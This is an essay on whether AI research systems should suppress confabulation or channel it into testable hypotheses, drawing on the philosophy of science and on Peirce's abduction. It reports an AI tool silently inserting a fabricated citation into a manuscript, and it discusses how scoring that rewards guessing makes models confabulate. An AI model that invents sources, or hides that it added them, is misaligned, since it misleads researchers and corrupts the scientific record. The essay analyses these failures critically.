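# Should AI research systems suppress confabulation or use it to generate hypotheses?

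## What confabulation is and how an AI research system is built

In artificial intelligence, confabulation means producing fluent, specific statements that sound supported but are not. For example, a chatbot confabulates when it gives the title, journal and year of a paper that does not exist. Most technical papers call this hallucination. Scientists now use AI systems to search the literature, propose hypotheses, plan experiments, analyse results and draft papers, and unsupported statements can enter at any of these stages.

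People who build and study AI research systems disagree about whether to suppress unsupported statements or channel them. Suppression means reducing them at every stage, whether by training the model differently, making it draw on retrieved documents or filtering its output. Channelling means letting the system propose them as candidates and accepting only those that pass a separate test. Much of the disagreement depends on which unsupported statements people have in mind.

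### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. To write, it picks one at random, weighted by probability, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Bown, in *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, gives the example of "the tail that wags the …", where "dog" is very likely but is not the only possible word. Developers train the model by adjusting it until it gives high probability to the words that actually follow in a large collection of text, and then train it further to behave as an assistant. Picking words this way includes no check against the world, but many current systems add checks around the model, such as a web search or a program that runs the code it writes.

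This one procedure produces true statements, false ones and new ideas. If the training text contains a fact thousands of times, the likely continuation is the true one. Bown asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for something more obscure, the full title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing that begins "Development and the". The model returned "Development and the Baldwin Effect: Evolution by Any Other Name?", whose second half is the title of a different paper, on alternative models of evolution. The answer was wrong, although it had the form of a title and its parts suited the topic. When a model is asked for an explanation that nobody has yet offered, it also combines parts that suit the topic into the expected form, but there is no record for the result to contradict, and it may be worthless or a good idea.

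The philosophy of science paper *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2026) extends the point to generative models that produce molecules or weather maps instead of sentences. These models also learn a distribution from examples and sample from it, and they are useful because their outputs go beyond the examples. But there are 10^130 possible amino-acid sequences of length 100, and no training set can determine which regions of that space correspond to anything real. Some outputs in regions with few training examples will therefore be wrong, and Rathkopf concludes that neither more data nor a better architecture will eliminate these errors.

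Part of the problem is easier to fix. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep guessing because developers grade them in a way that rewards it. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. If the test also deducts a point for each wrong answer, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average.

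### The word and its history

The term "confabulation" comes from neurology. In the nineteenth century the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described patients with damaged memories who made false statements they believed were correct. Korsakoff wrote of "pseudo-reminiscences". *Confabulations (I)* (Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues, 2011) recounts that Bonhoeffer, Wernicke, Pick and Kraepelin later called the phenomenon confabulation, from the Latin *fabula*, a story. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, a patient with damage to the frontal part of his brain. Henry correctly said that he was married and had four children, but he also said he had been married for four months, when it had been 30 years. Asked how he could have four children after four months, he said they were adopted. They were not, but he did not intend to deceive anyone.

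Healthy people do something similar. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson that Bortolotti discusses, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they mentioned qualities such as softness or colour, but never position. They had no access to the real cause of their choice, and gave a plausible explanation when asked for one.

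Older definitions require a confabulation to be false. Bortolotti prefers to define it by lack of evidence, since a person who cannot reach the relevant facts may still say something true by accident. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, a work on the philosophy of memory, reaches the same view, arguing that the same process can produce an accurate or an inaccurate memory. By the same argument, a reference that a model made up is still a confabulation even if it happens to match a real paper, while a claim that rested on good evidence and later proved false is an ordinary error.

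In medicine, hallucination means perceiving something that is not there. *Confabulation* (2024) reports that some writers on language models prefer the word "confabulation" because it does not suggest that a model has sensory experience, is less likely to offend people with mental illness, and implies no malice. "Hallucination" is still in use, but it has no settled meaning. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in their titles from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They use "confabulation" more narrowly, for a confident error that neither rewording the question nor changing the sampling settings will correct. The broad sense, an unsupported statement that appears as a supported one, also includes errors that rewording would fix.

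### False reports and conjectures

Suppose a researcher asks an AI system why a certain blood-pressure drug slows a degenerative nerve disease. The answer cites a 2019 paper that does not exist and gives a made-up figure, a 43% fall in an inflammatory protein in treated mice. It also explains that the drug blocks a channel in the brain's immune cells, which then release less of a substance that kills neurons, although nobody has tested this mechanism.

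The citation and the measurement are false reports, which are confabulations about what already exists or has already happened. Someone with access to the record can check them. The mechanism concerns something nobody knows, so only new work can settle whether it is right. It is a conjecture if it is proposed for testing and not presented as established.

Both policies exclude the made-up citation. Under suppression, the system searches a database before it cites and drops any reference it cannot find. Keeping such a reference would not help channelling either, because a reference is not a hypothesis about nature that an experiment could test.

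The policies differ slightly on the measurement. Both reject it as a report, but under channelling the system may drop the false claim that anyone took the measurement and keep the prediction that the protein will fall in treated mice, which a laboratory can check. The 43% figure has no evidential value in the meantime, and it must not be used later as evidence for the mechanism.

The disagreement is over what to do with the proposed mechanism, which no source supports. Under strict suppression, the system deletes it and reports that the mechanism is unknown, which is accurate but tells the researcher nothing new. Under a milder form of suppression, the system keeps the mechanism but attaches a warning. Under channelling, it labels the mechanism untested, lists it with other candidates and sends the best of them for testing.

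So a defender of channelling confabulation doesn't have to defend invented references, which do real damage. Fortune (2026) describes a case involving Topaz, a Columbia researcher who leads a team developing AI for healthcare. Topaz's AI tool silently inserted a fabricated source into a manuscript, and the journal noticed it. Topaz and colleagues then audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for fabricated references and, according to Fortune, found many.

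### Why wording and confidence matter

In the drug example, the system could write "The drug works by blocking this channel" or "One untested possibility is that the drug blocks this channel." Both sentences describe the same biology, but the first also falsely implies that somebody has shown this to be the mechanism. Whether an output is a confabulation therefore depends on both its content and whether it is presented as established or untested.

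Kim and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident incorrect answer, and they count an answer as confident unless it explicitly expresses uncertainty. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own papers had done so. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 recent methods, detection methods flagged answers expressing uncertainty more often than confident errors. A filter that uses such a method to suppress hallucinations could remove an openly tentative proposed mechanism and let through an invented citation.

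Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, conclude that if a model can only answer or abstain, its developer must choose between confident errors and the loss of valid information. Expressing uncertainty is a third option, provided the wording follows the model's internal uncertainty. If a model attaches "possibly" to everything, readers can't tell which claims are more likely to be right. There is some evidence that models have the internal signals this requires. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work in which larger models estimated fairly well how likely they were to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Good calibration on those questions does not guarantee good calibration on much more open ones, such as what a new mechanism for a disease might be.

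Rathkopf's definition of hallucination, which covers images and molecules as well as text, also depends on how outputs are interpreted. An output is a hallucination if it misrepresents its subject under the standard way of reading outputs of that kind, if the misrepresentation is unintended (unlike the deliberate simplifications in scientific models), and if it comes from the model's own generative activity rather than from errors in the training data or the input. Rathkopf's example is a website of computer-generated cats. The pictures misrepresent when read as photographs, because they depict no actual animal, but someone who knows their origin can still learn from them what cats look like in general. On this view, a warning label can keep an output from misleading anyone, but the output is still a hallucination.

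### The stages of a research pipeline

Most AI research systems follow the same basic steps. A generator, usually a language model, proposes candidates: hypotheses, programs, proofs or experimental designs. A ranking step orders them by promise, novelty or cost, because testing is nearly always more expensive than proposing. A verifier, which may be a laboratory experiment, a proof checker, a program that scores code, another model or a person, then tests the top candidates. An analysis step interprets the results, and a reporting step writes them up with references and figures. Results often go back to the generator for another round. In the drug example, the system might propose fifty mechanisms, rank them, send three to the laboratory, analyse the measurements and draft a paper. The proposing step is expected to produce unsupported mechanisms, but an unsupported measurement in the analysis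 or the paper is a serious failure.

### The two policies and their defenders

The case for suppressing confabulation starts from what language models are designed to do. The University of Oxford's *Large Language Models pose risk to science with false answers* describes a paper in which Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter argue that developers design these models to give helpful and convincing answers with no overriding guarantee of accuracy. They consider the models a direct threat to science and want restrictions on them. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the field's dominant benchmarks are scored, so that a model gains nothing by guessing when it is uncertain. Their reasoning is hard to fault when the confabulation is a false report, because a scientist who asks what the literature contains needs an accurate answer.

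Some laboratory scientists defend channelling. Broad (2024) interviewed several for the New York Times article *How Hallucinatory A.I. Helps Science Dream Up Big Breakthroughs*. The computer scientist Amy McGovern said that hallucinations give scientists ideas they might not otherwise have explored, and James Collins of MIT credited them with speeding up the search for new antibiotics. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, used the word "hallucination" in the title of a 2021 paper. His group fed random amino-acid sequences into a model trained to recognise the structural features of real proteins and obtained thousands of imaginary proteins. The group then wrote the designs into genes and put the genes into microbes, which made 129 proteins unknown in nature.

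These successes support channelling only for conjectures. Nobody presented Baker's designs as proteins that already existed, so they were not confabulations by the definitions above. Some of the scientists Broad describes reject the word hallucination for this reason and see such outputs as similar to early conjectures. Anima Anandkumar of Caltech, whose team used AI to design a catheter that resists bacteria, dislikes the term and insists that anything designed this way must be tested. Bown adds that creativity does not excuse inaccuracy, because people can generate ideas freely without mistaking them for facts.

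Rathkopf takes a position between the two policies. Since hallucinations will occur, Rathkopf judges the whole workflow rather than the model alone, and holds that a hallucination threatens reliability unless a later step filters it out or shows the user how far to discount it. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of molecular structure, sometimes draws a neat, compact fold for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. Its developers tried to suppress this by adding training examples from an older model that draws such stretches as loose loops, but this only partly worked. So the system also generates many candidate structures and ranks them, using a component trained to predict errors, a penalty for overlapping atoms and a bonus for structures that leave more of the protein exposed, as shapeless stretches tend to be. It gives the top-ranked structure a confidence score for the neighbourhood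 of each atom. The developers checked the ranking and the scores on data not used in training.

Weather forecasting uses a different safeguard. The generative model SEEDS produces a set of possible weather maps, typically 512, and some may show physically impossible combinations of temperature and pressure. Its developers cannot rule this out for any single map, so they rely on the whole set, whose probabilities they have compared with past weather. A few bad maps do little harm if they do not all err in the same direction.

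Rathkopf is wary of filters that measure an output against the training data. Aithal and colleagues built one for small image-generating models that discards samples for which the model's prediction fluctuates unusually during generation. It removed 95% of the hallucinations in their tests, where they knew exactly what the data should look like. In research, an output that falls between the known cases may be an error or a discovery, and such a filter would discard both. Rathkopf would have the workflow check outputs against what scientists know about the subject, which requires them to know a good deal already. Biologists understood shapeless proteins before AlphaFold 3 began to draw them incorrectly. Comparable knowledge may not exist for a disease whose workings are obscure, as in the drug example, and Rathkopf accepts that a reliable workflow may then be impossible to build.

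## Whether the origin of a hypothesis matters to its justification

Channelling confabulation into hypotheses depends on the idea that an unsupported origin doesn't count against a hypothesis if someone tests it properly afterwards. Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, gives two cases that show the idea's appeal. Sun worship inspired the astronomer Johannes Kepler to put the sun at the centre, and he then worked hard to derive the shape of the earth's orbit. Marxist theory guided the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko to new ways of growing wheat. Neither conviction was evidence about orbits or wheat. The important difference seems to be that Kepler's ellipses matched the observations, while Lysenko's methods failed.

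Philosophers call the process of conceiving an idea the context of discovery, and the assessment of the reasons for accepting it the context of justification. Whether the first has any bearing on the second is an old dispute, and for a long time most famous philosophers thought it did.

### Justifying a claim by its derivation or by its consequences

In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, Francis Bacon, René Descartes, Gottfried Leibniz and Isaac Newton all held that a scientist justifies a claim by deriving it correctly from observation. Philosophers now call such methods generative, because the procedure that generates a claim also justifies it. In Bacon's version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the investigator collects facts in tables, evaluates the tables, refines the results with further experiments and so arrives at secure knowledge.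 Nickles (1998) writes in *Discovery, logic of* that generating a claim by the correct method was close to deriving it logically and was the strongest justification the claim could have.

The rival approach is consequentialist. The scientist works out what would follow if the claim were true and compares those consequences with observation. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens took this view in the seventeenth century, when it was a minority position. Under this approach, two people who reach the same hypothesis, one by careful induction and the other in a dream, have the same justification for it once it has passed the same tests.

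Aufrecht summarises two reasons that the philosopher Larry Laudan gave in *Why was the Logic of Discovery Abandoned?* (1980) for why generative methods lost their standing. The first concerns what scientists were trying to discover. A law such as "all gases expand when heated" can plausibly come from a rule, such as observing several gases and then generalising, but a complicated theory takes some invention, so testing it afterwards looks more practical than deriving it. The second concerns certainty. Defenders of generative methods wanted infallible knowledge, which testing a theory's consequences cannot supply, since a theory nobody has thought of might make the same predictions. Derivation from observation lost its main advantage once philosophers accepted that it was fallible too.

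Laudan argues that hypotheses flourished in the seventeenth century, declined in the eighteenth and revived after that, as theories about unobservable particles gained and lost favor. In *Changing Fortunes of the Method of Hypothesis*, a review of Laudan's book, Lugg (1984) replies that many eighteenth-century scientists speculated boldly, and that Pasteur's and Koch's work in the nineteenth was as narrowly empirical as anything before it. John Herschel and William Whewell were among the first to stress that scientists could judge a theory without knowing how it arose, yet both defended forms of inductive inquiry that they took to be infallible. So giving up on certainty cannot fully explain why philosophers came to separate a theory's origin from its justification.

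AI research systems use both standards. A system that may assert only what its retrieved documents support applies a generative standard, because it accepts statements based on where they came from. A system that sends guesses to a laboratory for testing applies a consequentialist one. Laudan's contrast between laws and theories suggests where each is appropriate. A claim about what the literature contains can be derived from the documents. An untested mechanism, such as the blocked channel in the drug example, goes beyond them, so a system limited to what it can derive from its documents can never propose it.

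Some older discovery programs were closer to the generative side. BACON, a program from the early 1980s, searched tables of numbers for regularities, such as two quantities that vary in proportion. It reproduced Kepler's third law, which relates the planets' periods to their distances from the sun. A law found this way already fits the data it came from, although that fit is not an independent test. A language model's guess about a hidden mechanism may not have been fitted to any data.

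### Whewell, Reichenbach and Popper

In 1840, the Cambridge scholar Whewell divided discovery into three elements. The first is a "happy thought", for which nobody can give rules. The second is colligation, which means binding facts together under a general conception. *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences, Founded upon Their History* uses Kepler's law as an example. The planets' periods and distances were separate facts until Kepler related the squares of the periods to the cubes of the distances. The third element is verification, in which the result must explain the known facts, predict new ones and, ideally, extend to phenomena of a different kind, which Whewell called consilience.

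Much of this favours free conjecture. Information Philosopher's *William Whewell* reproduces aphorisms in which Whewell says that discoverers usually succeed by guessing, framing several tentative hypotheses and picking out the right one. Elsewhere he draws on Copernicus and Kepler to argue that trying wrong guesses is apparently the only way to reach right ones. Herschel likewise thought that scientists need not be "scrupulous" about how they arrive at general facts if they verify them carefully.

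But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on Whewell's account, the outcome of colligation must be inferable from the data before any testing, and colligation done properly already gives the hypothesis some justification. In the drug example, colligation would mean showing that the blocked channel ties together what biologists already know about the drug, the immune cells and the dying neurons, before anyone runs an experiment on mice. A system that only generates and tests hypotheses leaves this step out.

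Hans Reichenbach gave the two contexts their English names in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He wanted to keep the theory of knowledge separate from psychology. Actual thinking is vague and skips steps, and he thought no logically complete theory could follow it closely. He therefore argued that philosophers should study a "rational reconstruction", an orderly version of the reasoning, roughly in the form of a mathematician's published proof. A reconstruction is not faulty just because nobody actually thought that way. Laudan reads Reichenbach as including in it only what bears on whether the hypothesis is true or false.

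Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery and the context of justification differs slightly from the one later philosophers attributed to him. He gave philosophy the tasks of describing scientists' arguments, criticising them and advising scientists on the consequences of their decisions. In *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, Aufrecht (2018) argues from a close reading that the distinction separates psychology only from the descriptive task. On this reading, criticism belongs to neither context, and a rational reconstruction may contain logical errors for the critic to find. If Aufrecht is right, the closest match to Reichenbach's context of justification in an AI research system is the argument in the draft paper, not the experiment.

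Language models often supply a tidy rationale for a hypothesis they have already produced. We can treat this rationale as a reconstruction and judge it by the strength of its argument, even though it may be a false report of how the model reached the hypothesis, much like the reasons the shoppers gave for choosing their stockings.

Karl Popper drew the line between conceiving and testing more sharply. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he holds that inventing a theory neither needs logical analysis nor allows it, but that testing does allow it. Scientists start with an idea that has no justification yet and deduce conclusions from it. They check whether the conclusions are consistent with one another, whether the theory is empirical or merely true by definition, and whether it would be an advance on existing theories. Finally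 they compare its predictions with experiments, choosing above all predictions that the current theory contradicts. A failed prediction shows that the theory is false. A theory whose predictions hold has survived for the time being, but Popper denies that this makes it true or even probable.

Popper extended the point to knowledge in general in the lecture *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance*. Suppose *The Times* reports that the Prime Minister is returning to London early, and a reader doubts it. The sensible way to check is to ring a friend in the Prime Minister's office. The alternative is to ask the editor where the report came from, then who took the telephone call, then how that person recognised the caller's voice, and so on without end, because every witness relies on knowledge that came from somewhere else. Popper proposed asking how people can detect and eliminate error instead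 of which sources are reliable. A scientist challenged to name the basis of a conjecture may answer that it was only a guess and invite the challenger to help refute it.

### The argument for channelling

Applied to AI research systems, Popper's position gives the following argument:

1. Scientists should judge a hypothesis by how it performs in tests.
2. The origin of a hypothesis is not one of its tests.
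3. So an unsupported origin does not count against a hypothesis.

When a test can settle whether a hypothesis is true, the argument that its origin doesn't matter to its justification is very strong. A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. If it accepts a proof, the theorem holds, whether a mathematician planned the proof for years or a language model produced it by chance. Similarly, anyone can check a proposed factor of a large number by dividing. David Baker's proteins began as random sequences, but that was no objection to them once microbes had produced the proteins.

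Most scientific tests settle less. Suppose that mice given the drug live longer, as the proposed mechanism predicts. They might have lived longer by chance, or because the drug helps them in some other way. How much confidence the result deserves then depends partly on how likely the mechanism was before the test, which is its prior probability. Let *p* be the prior probability, *t* the chance that a true hypothesis passes, and *f* the false pass rate, meaning the share of false hypotheses that the test wrongly accepts. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a hypothesis is true once it has passed is

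*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Two hypotheses that pass the same test can deserve different levels of confidence if they come from different sources. Suppose the test passes 90% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones, and that one in five of a specialist's proposals is true, compared with one in a hundred of a careless generator's. If nothing else is known about the proposals, one that passes has a 69% probability of being true if it came from the specialist and 8% if it came from the generator. If the test instead passed only one in ten thousand false hypotheses, these probabilities would rise to more than 99.9% and about 99%, and the origin would hardly matter.

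More testing has the same effect as better testing. If the tests are independent, passing a second one raises the probability that the generator's hypothesis is true from 8% to 45%, and passing a third raises it to 88%. So a poor origin does not disqualify a hypothesis, but it does mean the hypothesis needs more testing. Where tests are quick and cheap, the extra testing may matter little. If each test takes two years and a colony of mice, the extra testing is a good reason to prefer a generator that is right more often.

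A defender of the argument could reply that the specialist's proposals have a higher prior probability because they take account of what the specialist knows, such as which molecules can reach the brain, and not because of their origin itself. A reviewer who knew all the same things could judge the two proposals on their content, and knowing who made them would add nothing. I think this is right in principle, and it explains why origin matters in practice. Reviewers rarely know everything relevant, so they use a source's record as a substitute for what they can't assess themselves.

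Popper would object to the calculation, since he denied that hypotheses become more probable by passing tests. Reichenbach disagreed, holding that scientific statements can only be probable to some degree. Popper's view is hard to apply when someone has to make a decision. A hospital considering a trial of the drug needs to know how likely the mechanism is to be real, but "not yet refuted" describes the specialist's hypothesis and the generator's equally well. Even Popper, in *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance*, allows that some papers in the *Physical Review* have more authority on a problem in physics than an article in *The Times*, although he says no source is beyond question.

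### Claims about what has already happened

The argument fails outright for false reports. Popper makes an exception for history, where questions of origin and validity can coincide because people have to go back to the sources to test a claim. The invented citation and measurement in the drug example are historical claims in this sense, and no new experiment can show that the paper exists or that anyone took the measurement.

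False reports also damage the tests of other claims. On Popper's account, scientists deduce a prediction from a theory using statements they have already accepted. To predict what the drug will do in mice, the researchers might rely on a published figure for how much of it reaches the brain. If an AI system invented that figure, the dose may be far too low, the mice may show no improvement, and the researchers may reject a mechanism that was correct. An invented figure can also make a wrong mechanism appear to pass. Scientists can trust the tests, as the first premise requires, only if the statements used in them have a sound origin. Whewell tolerated guesses, but he begins his chapter on facts as the materials of science by requiring that facts be true.

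### Whether discovery and justification come apart

Critics of the distinction mostly object to the picture of discovery as a flash of insight beyond rational analysis. In the late 1950s, N. R. Hanson separated the reasons for accepting a hypothesis from the reasons for suggesting it. He argued that when a certain type of hypothesis would, if true, make a surprising observation unsurprising, that is a reason to work out hypotheses of that type. He took this pattern of reasoning from Charles Sanders Peirce, who called it abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the pattern permits too much, since many hypotheses would remove the surprise, and that it does not explain how anyone thinks of a hypothesis to begin with. Laudan concludes that Hanson's method is a way to evaluate hypotheses, not to discover them.

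Hanson's distinction is still useful because "unsupported" can mean two things. The drug mechanism may have no evidence in its favour but still be suggested for a good reason, for instance because it would explain why patients on the drug decline more slowly. Another proposal may have neither evidence nor a good reason behind it. Thomas Nickles uses the term "heuristic appraisal" for judging how promising an idea is for further work, as opposed to how well established it is. Channelling needs this kind of appraisal whenever a system proposes more hypotheses than a laboratory can test, and the appraisal includes judging the reasons for suggesting each one.

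Thomas Kuhn objected on historical grounds, arguing in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that there is often no moment at which a discovery occurs. Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley each obtained oxygen by heating solids, but Priestley did not recognise it as a new sort of gas. Antoine Lavoisier presented the oxygen theory of combustion in 1777, but took oxygen to be a "principle of acidity" and not an element. The modern idea of oxygen took shape while people were experimenting, so nobody conceived it first and then tested it. Kuhn also doubted that any set of rules could determine whether to accept a finished theory. This is a problem for the first premise, which assumes that scientists can agree on what a test has shown.

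People disagree partly because they use the same words for different distinctions. Hoyningen-Huene (2006), in *Context of discovery versus context of justification and Thomas Kuhn*, revisits a 1987 list of these distinctions. Aufrecht lists the seven: successive processes in time; factual versus normative processes; empirical versus logical factors; history, psychology and sociology versus philosophy; types of question; influences external versus internal to science; and descriptive versus normative perspectives. A person can accept some and reject others. On Aufrecht's reading, Kuhn accepted the distinction between how scientists think and what justifies their conclusions, but rejected the separation of history from philosophy and of values from logic.

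Hoyningen-Huene regards the contrast between descriptive and normative perspectives as a core that nobody has attacked. Thomas Sturm and Gerd Gigerenzer, whom Aufrecht quotes, distinguish asking how someone came to accept a claim from asking whether the claim is justified. These questions are different even if scientists work on both at the same time. This answers the objection from oxygen, and it also applies to AI systems that revise a hypothesis after every experiment, where proposing and testing are not clearly separate. Aufrecht doubts that the core is universal, because Reichenbach's own distinction was between two descriptions, and prefers to judge each version of the distinction by its usefulness for a given purpose.

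The two-question version is not enough to defend channelling, though, because showing that two questions differ does not show that the answer to one is irrelevant to the other. Hoyningen-Huene explicitly leaves open whether historical information can help to evaluate a discovery, and sometimes it can. In one of Aufrecht's examples, primatologists went into the field expecting aggressive males and passive females. If such an expectation suggests a hypothesis and also influences what the observers notice, the observations will tend to confirm the hypothesis. Someone who knows where the hypothesis came from therefore has a reason, not available from the results alone, to ask for observers who do not share the expectation.

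## Abduction: proposing hypotheses and choosing which to test

In the drug example, somebody has to choose which three of the fifty proposed mechanisms to test in the laboratory, without experimental evidence about any of them. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who studied this problem, divided inquiry into three stages. Abduction supplies an explanatory hypothesis, deduction works out what the hypothesis predicts, and induction tests the predictions.

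Philosophers disagree about whether abduction in Peirce's sense means inventing hypotheses, choosing among them, or both. Language models have made it easy to invent hypotheses, so much of the difficulty in an AI research system is choosing which ones to test.

### Peirce's schema and Frankfurt's objection

In lectures at Harvard in 1903, Peirce gave abduction the logical form that Hanson later took up:

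1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

For the drug, C is the slower decline of patients who take it, and A is the blocked channel.

Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that nobody can get a new idea from Peirce's schema. The hypothesis A already appears in the second premise, so the reasoner must have thought of it before drawing the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* describes a reading that avoids this problem, in which abduction means judging a hypothesis worth investigating without accepting it as true. People would then use the schema to choose which of their existing ideas to test.

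Some scholars defend the other reading, on which abduction invents the hypothesis. Mohammadian, in *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, discusses Anderson's reply that the reasoner may arrive at the premise and the conclusion at the same moment. Mohammadian answers that the reasoner could still have thought of the hypothesis earlier, but gives more weight to Hoffmann's objection that the schema does not describe how the hypothesis arises. This objection also applies to Hanson's version. For example, knowing that gravity would explain why an apple falls doesn't tell us how Newton came to think of gravity.

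Frankfurt eventually rejected the filter reading too, because the schema admits too many hypotheses. Igor Douven, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, suggests that making a fact "a matter of course" could mean explaining it satisfactorily, which few hypotheses do. This helps only if someone can recognise a satisfactory explanation, and language models make that harder. They can fluently explain how almost any mechanism would produce the slower decline, so passing Peirce's schema is weak evidence that a mechanism is worth testing in the laboratory.

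### Insight and the economy of research

Mohammadian argues in *Abduction* that Peirce's mature theory includes both inventing hypotheses and choosing among them, as two phases of one process. Peirce imagined a physicist encountering a new phenomenon. The cause might be the positions of the planets or a mystical word spoken by the dowager empress of China. There are "trillions of trillions" of possible hypotheses and only one is true, yet the physicist comes close to it after at most a dozen guesses.

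Peirce attributed this success to an instinct for guessing that he called insight. Insight produces hypotheses and keeps the absurd ones from coming up. He thought humans could not have survived without it, and Mohammadian gives the example of an ancestor who wrongly guesses "I can outrun a tiger." Insight works without deliberate reasoning, so people can't say exactly why their best guesses seem plausible. Peirce thought it was wrong more often than right, though not overwhelmingly so.

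In the second phase, the investigator ranks the guesses by what Peirce called the economy of research, meaning economy of money, time, thought and energy. The most important criterion is how much of these a test would require. Others include refutability (how readily a test could show the hypothesis to be false), fruitfulness (how much further inquiry it would open up), simplicity, breadth of scope and consistency with well-confirmed beliefs.

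Mohammadian uses a discovery from the 1960s to illustrate how much effort it can take to test a hypothesis. The radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson kept detecting a faint signal even when they pointed their antenna at empty sky. New York City was the easiest possible source to check, because they only had to turn the antenna towards it. Checking whether pigeons in the antenna were responsible meant removing the birds and cleaning up after them, and ruling out the remains of a nuclear test took a long period of observation. The signal turned out to be radiation left over from the Big Bang, but it still made sense to check New York first.

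A high rank is therefore not evidence of truth. Peirce wrote that abduction "commits us to nothing" and only places a hypothesis on "our docket of cases to be tried". Mohammadian notes that some later philosophers think virtues such as simplicity make a hypothesis more likely to be true. Even if they are right, a rank that also reflects the cost of testing cannot serve as a probability. If an AI system ranks the blocked channel first partly because the test is cheap, the draft paper should not cite that rank as support for the mechanism.

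### Ranking before the tests and after them

Many philosophers now use "abduction" to mean "inference to the best explanation", a term Gilbert Harman introduced in 1965 for concluding that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any rival. This is closer to accepting a hypothesis than to proposing one for testing, which is what Peirce meant by abduction.

Peter Lipton's account of inference to the best explanation, which Mohammadian examines in detail, has two filters. The first reduces all conceivable explanations to the few that scientists take seriously, using their background beliefs and any revealing contrasts. Lipton's example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who asked why childbed fever killed more women in one maternity ward of a Vienna hospital than in another. Diet could not explain the difference, because it was similar in both wards. The second filter is experiment.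 Women in the two wards gave birth in different positions, so Semmelweis changed the position in the first ward, but the death rate stayed the same. He then had medical students disinfect their hands after autopsies, and the rate fell to that of the second ward. If several explanations survive both filters, Lipton ranks them by virtues such as simplicity and scope, and infers that the best one is the most likely to be true.

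Peirce and Lipton rank hypotheses by nearly the same virtues, but Peirce ranks untested hypotheses to decide what to test, while Lipton ranks hypotheses that have passed their tests to decide what to believe. Mohammadian explains the difference by underdetermination, the possibility that several theories fit all the evidence equally well. Peirce expected testing to eliminate every explanation except the true one, so he did not need to rank explanations afterwards.

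An AI research system can easily confuse the two rankings. Suppose it scores fifty untested mechanisms by how well they would explain the patients' slower decline, then calls the highest-scoring one the best explanation in its draft paper. It has drawn Lipton's conclusion without applying his second filter. Gerhard Schurz's more recent account, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is closer to Peirce's. Schurz regards a pattern of abduction as a "search strategy" that leads in reasonable time to a promising conjecture, which scientists must then test.

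### Why a system that generates freely needs a middle stage

A language model that generates freely invents hypotheses, as Peirce thought insight does, but it does much less to restrict them to those likely to be true. Because it learned from human writing, it seldom proposes absurd causes. But its training favours text that people would be likely to write, whereas Peirce's insight is a tendency to guess correctly about nature. Likely text tends to be correct only where the literature is already on the right track. For a disease that nobody understands, a proposed mechanism can sound plausible and still have almost no chance of being right.

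So the ranking step between the generator and the laboratory has to narrow the list of candidates. Lipton's contrasts can rule out some of them with almost no effort. For example, if other drugs lower blood pressure just as much but do not slow the nerve disease, then lower blood pressure alone cannot explain the effect, and we can rule out every mechanism that relies on it alone.

The laboratory can use Peirce's criteria to rank the remaining mechanisms. One that it can check in cultured cells within a week should usually come before one that needs a two-year study in mice. The blocked-channel hypothesis is easy to refute, because it predicts that the drug will not help animals that lack the channel. A proposal that the drug "creates a healthier environment for neurons" is compatible with almost any result, so it should rank near the bottom. The blocked-channel hypothesis is also fruitful,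 because if it is right, other drugs that block the channel become worth trying.

False reports can spoil this ranking just as they spoil tests. For example, the system might estimate the cost of an experiment from a made-up protocol. A system that channels confabulation therefore has to suppress false reports before it ranks anything.

### Whether language models perform abduction

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models only appear to perform abduction. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thickened oil and conclude, as a mechanic might, that the battery is more likely. They argue that the model is reproducing how people write about such problems, without weighing any causes. They distinguish weak abduction, which suggests plausible hypotheses, from strong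 abduction, which infers the best one. Models seem to manage the first and sometimes the second, but they do not check their explanations against the world unless someone adds other tools.

Most of this is compatible with channelling, which leaves the checking to a separate stage. Floridi and colleagues themselves recommend using models to suggest hypotheses for people to evaluate. A greater difficulty is what they call over-abduction, in which a model offers an explanation when a careful person would ask for more information. If a faulty instrument produces a strange reading, a system that always offers an explanation will propose a new mechanism, and the laboratory may spend money testing it.

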